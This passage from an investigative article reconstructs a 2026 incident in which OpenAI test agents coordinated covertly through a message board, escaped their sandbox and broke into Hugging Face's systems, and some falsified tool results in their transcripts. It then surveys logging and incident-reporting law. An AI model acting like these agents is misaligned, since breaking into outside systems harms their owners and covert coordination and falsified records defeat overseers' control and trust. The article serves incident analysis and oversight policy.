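The credentials, hostname and account are unlikely to have all matched by chance. According to OpenAI, the credentials showed that the two companies might be investigating the same incident, and the hostname and account supported this further.

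Hugging Face's records led to a server and an account it did not control, while OpenAI's led from its own agents to credentials for someone else's systems. Securely linking OpenAI's agents to the attack required both sets of records. The timing also involved some luck, because agents set off the alert of 19 July by breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face followed up the hostname.

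### The earlier warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble well before that. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

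Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from agents knocked the store offline. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the store. The responders took it down, saved its storage, removed the shared credential that agents had been using and blocked the weak points they had found. A rebuilt store went into service on 6 July. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had a new message board.

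The July responders repaired a compromised server, which was a sensible reaction to what looked like a security breach. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered, even though the June responders had found the board a week earlier. The two alerts involved the same test and the same store. A pattern of behaviour connected them, but OpenAI had no procedure for escalating such a pattern. Its plan now includes specific triggers for unauthorised coordination between agents.

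Repairing the server also could not change the internal research model behind most of the activity. That model had been in training while agents were using an earlier board, and OpenAI later found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more common during one of the training runs that contributed to it. An investigator who connected the two alerts on 5 July would have had good reason to expect the agents to try again.

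### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). Willison called the timeline extremely detailed in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), Forlini contrasted the timeline's 23 printed pages with how little OpenAI had released by then.

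*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, as quoted by skybrian, reports that investigators recovered about 17,600 actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. According to noze's daily totals, 7,677 of them, or 44%, took place on 11 July.

The first of these actions came two days before any data left Hugging Face's servers. The timeline goes back that far because Hugging Face worked from the agents' own logs on a code sandbox, which victims of an intrusion rarely have. The logs recorded the agents' preparations as well as the intrusion.

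Hugging Face says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. That fits OpenAI's separate table of events, in which internal data first came out at 04:38 on 11 July, 58 hours before the last action that Hugging Face recovered.

The timeline calls the intruder "an autonomous AI agent". METR, which had access to the transcripts, found about 700 agents, each with its own task and its own stored reasoning. Hundreds of them shared credentials, tools and a base of operations, so their actions would have looked much alike from outside. Hugging Face could establish in great detail what happened to its systems, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to determine which agent took each of the 17,600 actions.

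### From 1.2 million entries to 70,000 messages

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August, on terms that let OpenAI remove non-public information from what they published. Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of transcripts.

OpenAI had copied the relevant part of the package store on 20 July. The copy contained about 20 million entries, most of them left over from the agents' other attempts to cheat. The agents had come to start every message with the same two letters, and about 1.2 million entries began that way. With help from an OpenAI researcher, METR sampled the remaining 18.8 million and found nothing that looked like deliberate communication.

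Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Each entry could hold only a short text, so an agent sharing a file had to split it into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The researchers' software grouped pieces with matching labels, put them in order and tried to open the result. It identified 5,855 files, of which 4,489 opened correctly and the rest were incomplete or damaged. About 63,000 entries were ordinary messages, such as questions, answers and assignments. Including a few thousand items that the sorting rules probably missed, there were more than 70,000 messages and files, so the raw entry count overstates the traffic by a factor of about 17.

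The messages were terse and full of abbreviations. "PHASEONE", which appeared in many of them, was an agent that had named itself after its task, but the researchers at first thought it was a stage of a joint project. To avoid such mistakes, they traced messages to the transcripts of the agents that wrote and read them, where the surrounding reasoning often explained what a message meant.

Tracing also showed that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent. However, nothing prevented an agent from posting under another's name, and on 13 July one did so by accident. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, 19 had published keys and the board held 429 signed messages. Signatures could prove that two messages came from the same key holder, but an investigator still needed a transcript to identify the agent.

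### Testing whether the transcripts were complete

OpenAI gave the researchers about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of particular Hugging Face systems. Such searches tend to miss agents that helped in ways nobody has thought to search for.

METR used the message board to measure how much was missing from the transcripts. The researchers drew messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If the transcripts were complete, the researchers would find a transcript for every message.

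| Transcripts | Messages tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First 285 | 15 about the attack (METR's test) | METR found the authors of 3, and OpenAI later found 6 |
| First 285 | About 300 about the attack (OpenAI's test) | OpenAI traced 25% and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity |
| All 1,300 or so | 100 of any kind (METR's test) | METR found the exact action behind 93, and a likely author for 6 more |

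After the first two tests OpenAI supplied a much larger set. This time it searched for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the main board, which produced 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The third row of the table shows how much difference that made. (METR's detailed breakdown of the hundred messages adds up to 101, so one of its counts is probably off by one.)

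A hundred messages is a small sample, but a result this good is hard to get by chance. If the set contained the authors of only 95% of messages, the probability of finding at least 99 of 100 would be:

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037

METR concludes that the agents in its set wrote well over 95% of the messages. The sample is consistent with this but does not rule out a share of only 96%. The share of activity on record is lower, a bit over 90%, because many transcripts have gaps.

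The test would miss any agent that joined the attack without touching the main board, because both the sampled messages and the search that produced the larger set start from that board. Such agents may be rare. OpenAI estimates that the board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised communication that went through the package store, and METR's scans suggest that only a small minority took place elsewhere. But agents exchanged some files through outside services, and another message board had been running for about five hours before the main one started. A useful further test would be to draw actions at random from Hugging Face's log and look for the agent behind each.

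The larger set of transcripts changed the researchers' findings as well as their confidence in them. When they had only 285 transcripts, they were very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been, and they did not yet know that agents had falsified parts of the transcripts.

### Estimating when each action happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it lacked the time and computing power to recover them. Without these timestamps, nobody could tell whether an agent had changed course before or after a particular discovery.

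The researchers noticed that agents often saw the time while they worked. An agent might ask its computer for the date, for example, or receive a web page with the current time attached. Each of these moments fixed one point in the transcript. For the actions in between, the researchers assumed that every step took equally long:

t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two known times, k₁ and k₂ are the step numbers at which the agent saw them, and k is the number of the step whose time is being estimated. If an agent saw the time 10:00 at step 200 and 10:10 at step 240, step 210 is a quarter of the way along, so its estimated time is 10:02:30. But if step 205 was a command that ran for eight minutes, the other 39 steps took two minutes in total, and step 210 actually happened at about 10:08:30.

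METR measured such errors by hiding one known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. The median error over about 139,000 trials was about 12 seconds. Nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours.

These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster and most trials therefore took place where estimating was easiest. Estimating is harder in long stretches without a known time and at the beginnings and ends of runs, where METR warns that some estimates may be off by hours. As a separate check, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions. The times that agents had seen were accurate to within seconds, and the ten estimates between them to within a few minutes.

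The estimated times are precise enough to show hundreds of agents shifting from one project to another over a morning, but often too coarse to show which of two agents did something first. As with clock errors, if two estimates may each be off by a minute, they must be more than two minutes apart to establish the order. METR had this problem when it traced how agents learned to falsify tool results. At least three agents seem to have done it before the one whose method spread through the board, but the researchers could not say whether these were separate discoveries or errors in the estimated times. One case appeared to predate the board, which they concluded was probably a mistake.

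The board partly solves this problem because its entries have their own timestamps. An agent that used a method it had read there must have done so after the post appeared, whatever the estimated time of its action.

### Lost and falsified records

#### Activity lost in resets

An agent's computing environment occasionally reset, which erased the latest part of its transcript and returned the agent to an earlier state. Messages already on the board survived. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it was seeing messages from itself that it did not remember sending. Two of the hundred sampled messages, both from that agent, came from erased periods. METR estimates that resets erased 3% to 4% of what agents did after finding the board.

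Other transcripts stop too early. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after their likely author's transcript ended. A large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, also stopped at once, at about 01:30 on 12 July. METR thinks some outside process shut them down but doesn't know what it was. It is not known what those agents would have submitted.

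#### Falsified tool results

At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contain tool results that agents had falsified. For those steps, the transcript does not reliably show what the agent ran or what the tool returned. In their reasoning, the agents said they falsified results because of the imagined scorer, and METR found no case in which an agent did so to mislead a human reader.

All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious experiments. The preparations were visible in the same transcripts, and the agents described what they were doing in their written reasoning, with no apparent attempt to disguise it. METR argues that if any agent had gone on to falsify its record on a large scale, there should also be cases of intermediate size, and it found none. The argument is reasonable, but the better an agent hid its falsification, the less likely anyone would be to find it. The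 figure of 96 is also a minimum, because the search missed at least one agent that the researchers already knew about.

OpenAI's report appears to disagree. It acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records but says that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both reports could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts that METR read. ExploitGym's grader, for example, did not use transcripts. Neither report explains the discrepancy.

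#### A late copy of the board

Agents obtained administrator credentials for the package store on 13 July and had administrator access again on 19 July. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By then, agents could probably have edited or deleted messages.

METR saw agents try to do this and fail, and could see little reason for them to want to, but it had no transcripts from 19 July. Message tracing shows that nearly all the messages in the copy have a real author, but it is of limited help because deleted messages cannot appear in the sample.

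The reverse check would start with the transcripts and look for each message on the board. The researchers did build a list of messages from the transcripts, with about 110,000 items, far more than the copy of the board has. They think most of the extra items are posts that agents tried and failed to make, and some are duplicates. That is probably right, but deleted messages would also produce extra items.

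### A participant as analyst

Hugging Face and METR had far more material than people could read, so both used AI models to analyse it. Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and reported finishing in hours an analysis that usually takes days. METR had similar trouble with safety filters until OpenAI turned them off.

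Many of METR's transcripts were millions of tokens long, with a token averaging about three-quarters of a word. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 150 hours to read a transcript of three million tokens, and about a century of full-time work to read all 1,300 if that length were typical. Copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers checked selected passages themselves.

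GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice because about 5% of the agents in the incident had run on it. The rest ran on the internal research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

The analysis contained ordinary errors. One copy left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The researchers did not notice some of these errors for a while, and they expect others remain.

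The researchers were also concerned that the model tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second copy of the model review the case, it replied that the first copy might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

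METR found no sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out. A model that had joined other agents in activity it knew to be off limits might also cover for them. Unintended bias seems more likely than lying, and it would also make the findings too favorable to the agents. Having another company's model read a sample of the transcripts would be a useful check, because it should make different mistakes.

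### Which findings hold up

The main sequence of events is well established. METR and OpenAI agree to within about ten minutes on when the credentials were discovered, when internal data first leaked and when the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. The two accounts are not fully independent, since OpenAI drew on METR's work and METR relied on the companies for some technical details. But the outline could be false only if the board entries, transcripts and Hugging Face's logs were all wrong in compatible ways.

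Some apparent conflicts between the accounts are differences in definition. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt store to 16:01 on 8 July, while METR says the main board started at about 23:00. METR also says that the agent that founded the board had discovered about seven hours earlier that it could create entries, and had made some as tests. OpenAI is probably counting the first test entry, and METR the first message meant for other agents. Definitions do not explain why OpenAI says the agent on 10 July found 14 working credentials while METR says it found two.

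The scale of the cooperation is also well supported. About 1,200 agents used the board, even if a tenth of the activity is missing and 7% of the transcripts contain some false results. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. Individual labels may be wrong, but a great many would have to be wrong for the true share to be a small minority.

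Findings that something did not happen are weaker. Researchers can check the transcript when the model flags a falsified result, but when it finds no serious attempt to deceive people, they have to trust that it missed nothing. An earlier search for deception had missed the falsified tool results entirely. METR's conclusion that agents rarely reasoned about hiding from humans is therefore provisional, as is its finding that only three to six agents considered alerting a person and none did.

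The agents' motives are uncertain too. OpenAI describes the break-in as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. METR had the model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking information about the scorer, and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents mentioned both, and the researchers did not have time to check the labels. The motive affects what OpenAI should change, because keeping solutions off the internet would do little to stop agents that already know the flag and are looking for information about the scorer.

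There is good evidence that impossible tasks contributed to the incident. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. In a test after the incident, OpenAI gave the models the standing instructions and surrounding software that it uses in its products, and their tendency to break into systems outside their task fell more than a hundredfold. This result shows what might prevent a similar incident, but the test did not replay this one.

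Nobody has published a replay, and outsiders could not run one because OpenAI has restricted access to the research model. It is therefore unclear how much any single agent mattered. The agent that found the credentials on 10 July was answering a request posted on the board a day earlier, and other agents were also looking. Without that agent, the break-in might still have happened a little later.

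## Who must keep the records and who may examine them

METR could trace messages to the agents that wrote them because OpenAI had stored the transcripts and chose to share them. If OpenAI had deleted or withheld them, outsiders would have had little more than Hugging Face's account. Most laws requiring companies to log what their AI systems do have not yet taken effect, and incident-reporting laws largely leave the investigation to the company involved.

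### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its most detailed rules only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, and systems that are part of the regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that buys valves would probably not count as high-risk, so these rules would not have helped the pump manufacturer.

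Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people notice risks and major modifications, and monitor the system once customers are using it. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. The provider of an agent that screens job applicants can decide whether to log the agent's written reasoning or the identity of any other agent that assigned it the task.

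The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, may both have to keep these logs. Each must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*, although other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. If a hiring agent calls another company's background-check service, neither the provider nor the deployer controls that service's log, and the AI Act may not require anyone to keep it.

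These articles do not require the two companies to use a shared identifier in their logs or to synchronize their clocks. Both companies could comply fully and still leave an investigator unable to match their records. Six months is also short. Anthropic found its January incident in August, by which time a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence.

Companies typically log inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* also criticises this practice, but for a different reason. It argues that such logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who had delegated what, or who was supposed to be checking. That is a demanding reading of an article that never mentions delegation, but it identifies the information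 that was missing in the valve case.

The logging rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and further units of the same model share the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

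### Reporting serious incidents

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious damage to health, property or the environment. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

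A provider must report once it has established that its system caused the incident, or that there is a reasonable likelihood that it did. This rule would be hard to apply in a case like the booking outage, where each of five providers could truthfully say that the service would have failed even without its agent. The definition includes indirect causes, which should rule out most such excuses. But each provider would still file its own report, and the article does not require the reports to refer to one another.

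The provider also investigates the incident. Until it informs the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule protects some of the evidence but does not stop another company from deleting its own log.

If a deployer is the first to notice an incident, it must tell the provider "immediately". Under draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), this means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). In sectors that already have equivalent reporting rules, such as finance, the AI Act requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights.

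Under a separate set of duties, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track, document and report serious incidents, whatever their customers use the models for. According to *Article 113* of the EU AI Act, these duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine these providers took effect a year later. The Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, asks providers to describe the incident's chain of events and analyze its root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved.

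Two US states have passed their own laws on reporting AI incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sets a shorter reporting deadline than California's.

| Rule | Who must report | Deadline | What they must keep | Applies from |
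|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements, 10 for a death, 15 for other incidents | System logs for at least six months, once the logging rules apply | August 2026, formally |
| EU code of practice | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Documentation of the incident for at least five years | August 2025 for the underlying legal duty |
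| California | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Full versions of safety documents they published with redactions, for five years | January 2026 |
| New York | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | No general duty to keep agents' transcripts | January 2027 |

None of these rules requires different companies to keep records that can be joined. The code's five-year retention requirement applies to what a company gathers about an incident it has recognised. If nobody recognises the incident, the company has no file to keep, and the underlying transcripts may disappear.

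The classification of the Hugging Face break-in also depends heavily on definitions. California counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt. Its law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it. The agents' falsified tool results might qualify, but OpenAI could argue that the agents were trying to fool an imagined scorer. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches fits the break-in much better.

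### Standards for what a log should contain

Companies will look to technical standards for the details that Article 12 leaves out. ISO/IEC 24970, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes common capabilities for logging events in AI systems and a way to structure the information. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. The standards are voluntary, but once the EU publishes a reference to a European standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows that standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Both projects deal with logging by a single AI system, so a company could follow them and still have logs that do not match its business partners'.

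Guidance on agents goes further than the law. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) published the 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, with a companion report on managing the risks of agents. One of its ten principles is auditability, which means authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a task.

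The companion report divides the work between developers and deployers. Developers should build logs that capture inputs, tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. They should also let users inspect what the agent did for them. Deployers should protect the logs from tampering and set up alerts. Because the logs may contain users' private data, they also need protection from theft.

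A log of rejected plans might have shown whether the purchasing agent had considered stopping at €50. But the log would contain only what the model wrote, so it would have the same limits as any written reasoning.

For groups of agents, the report makes the operator of the orchestration layer (the software that assigns and coordinates the work) responsible for keeping audit trails coherent, even across organisations. That is sensible when one company coordinates everything. The valve case involved three companies and no coordinator, so nobody would have been responsible. In July 2026, OpenAI ran all the agents, but they coordinated through a message board it had not set up.

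Bengio and colleagues see regulators converging on audit trails that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. Article 12 explicitly requires only that the trails be automatic, and does not mention tampering or decisions. China may be further along in identifying agents. Its cyberspace regulator has called for a central platform for registering agents, and one of its standards committees is developing identity codes for individual running copies of an agent. These codes could help investigators join records if other companies' logs included them.

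### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed on terms for the outside investigation on 29 July. No law set those terms. The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, for two days each time, after their first two drafts raised questions about the data.

The agreement listed seven questions:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had;
- what they did, and in what order;
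- how they reasoned;
- whether they hid their actions;
- whether they worked together;
- whether the test itself contributed, a question OpenAI asked to add.

Redwood Research noted that the scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. It also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, so it did not include the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure.

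The researchers spoke to nine OpenAI staff in some depth and could request data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not question the internal research model, which was off limits even to OpenAI's own researchers.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the researchers made some changes as a result. They took no payment but used OpenAI's models for free, which accounts for the roughly $400,000 cost of the analysis. According to the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

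#### The dispute over the terms

Critics welcomed the report but objected to these terms. Some thought three people and seven questions were far too few for an incident of this size, and that the later break-in deserved a separate inquiry. Others said the work was not independent because OpenAI could edit the report and decline to invite the researchers again. They argued that OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny of a real one. Some want Congress to subpoena what the researchers did not see.

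METR replies to part of this in a footnote. Its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. The researchers acknowledge that this influenced "judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but they stand by their conclusions.

The admission is unusually candid, and the concern behind it is reasonable as long as companies are free to refuse. But readers can't tell which passages the researchers softened. The critics' argument about access to data is weaker, since OpenAI supplied far more transcripts after the researchers complained, and the added transcripts changed the researchers' findings.

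The limits on the outside researchers' scope probably did more harm than the redactions. The researchers had no mandate to check OpenAI's findings on how training and standing instructions affected the agents' behaviour, and those findings matter for preventing another incident.

### What METR had asked for

METR published a proposal for such investigations the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. Investigators would examine what the agents did and why, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedies would work.

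| What the proposal calls for | What the researchers got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
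| A judgement on the planned remedies | Out of scope |

For still deeper investigations, METR suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This would be a counterfactual replay of the training rather than of the incident. Retraining a large model could be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to use smaller models or repeat only part of the training.

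METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts sooner. The work at OpenAI fits the description of an early investigation fairly well. Its main weakness as a first stage is that nobody is required to follow it with a full investigation.

### Access that a company cannot refuse

The EU already has some power to compel access. The July 2026 amendments gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. The office is responsible for most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, such as a chatbot sold by the company that trained its model. During an inspection, its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal files. The office can also order a company to explain its system and preserve relevant data,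 and appoint outside experts to help. A company that refuses an inspection risks penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

The power to order a company to preserve data may be the most useful of these powers for reconstructing an incident, because it can stop routine deletion. But the AI Office has to know about the incident first. It can open a case up to five years after an infringement ends, and a company that kept its logs for only six months may have already deleted them by then.

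These powers exist to establish whether a company broke the AI Act, so a well-advised company will answer the questions it has to and volunteer little else. The AI Office must also hear the company's defence and protect its business secrets, and it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the act. It publishes its decisions on infringements and binding commitments, but it does not have to publish a full account of how an incident happened.

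The Commission may soon test its powers over the models themselves. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that after the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December 2026. The Next Web (October 2026) reported that the Commission had already asked the companies how they contain and test their models.

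Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. The act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies can say that they intended only a simulation, and the Commission can reply that the agents broke into real servers. If the companies' argument succeeded, European regulators would have little power over incidents like the one in July, however much data the companies had kept.

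### Proposals for a standing investigator

About a decade ago, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board modelled on the NTSB. Some of METR's critics now want a law that would give a neutral body similar access after serious AI incidents. Such a body could choose its own questions and write its own report without worrying about whether a company would invite it back.

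In 2022 the United States set up a similar body for cyberattacks, the Cyber Safety Review Board, made up of government officials and outside experts. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, though its 2024 report on a break-in at Microsoft, which relied on voluntary cooperation, sharply criticized the company. Some members also worked for companies in the industry the board examined. In January 2025 the government dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies. An AI board would need the power to demand records, and members whom the government could not easily dismiss.

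Privacy is a serious objection to sharing the records, because transcripts of agents at work may contain customers' emails, medical details or passwords. Giving copies to another organisation creates one more place from which this information could leak. The risk was smaller at OpenAI, where the agents were taking a test and the researchers worked on the company's premises. In most cases, an investigation body could also work on site and take away only the passages it needed.

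Trade secrets are harder to protect, since an investigator who wants to know why a model misbehaved may need to see how the company trained it. OpenAI withheld even some figures about its transcripts to protect trade secrets. A public body, rather than the company under investigation, could make the final decision on redactions after reading everything and hearing from the company. But the company would have to trust the body's staff, some of whom might later work for its competitors.

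Companies also fear that a frank account will help someone sue them. US law keeps NTSB reports out of civil lawsuits for damages, and an AI body could have the same rule. Victims would still need the facts, so the rule should protect the body's conclusions but let victims seek the original logs in court. The pump manufacturer, for example, would need the procurement service's log more than the body's conclusions about it.

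The cost depends on how many incidents the body investigates. METR's May 2026 report on risks inside AI companies documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. At $400,000 each, the computing for 44 investigations would cost $17.6 million, before paying any investigators. Most cases would need far less computing than the July incident did. The body could also investigate only the few worst cases itself and leave the rest to the companies. Someone independent would have to decide which cases were worst, because a company could otherwise classify its most embarrassing incident as minor.

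A national body would also have trouble getting records held in other countries. OpenAI's agents entered Australian government websites, but OpenAI, an American company, holds the transcripts that would explain why. Annex 13 gives the countries involved in an air accident the right to take part in a single investigation, but Australia has no equivalent right to join an American inquiry into AI agents.
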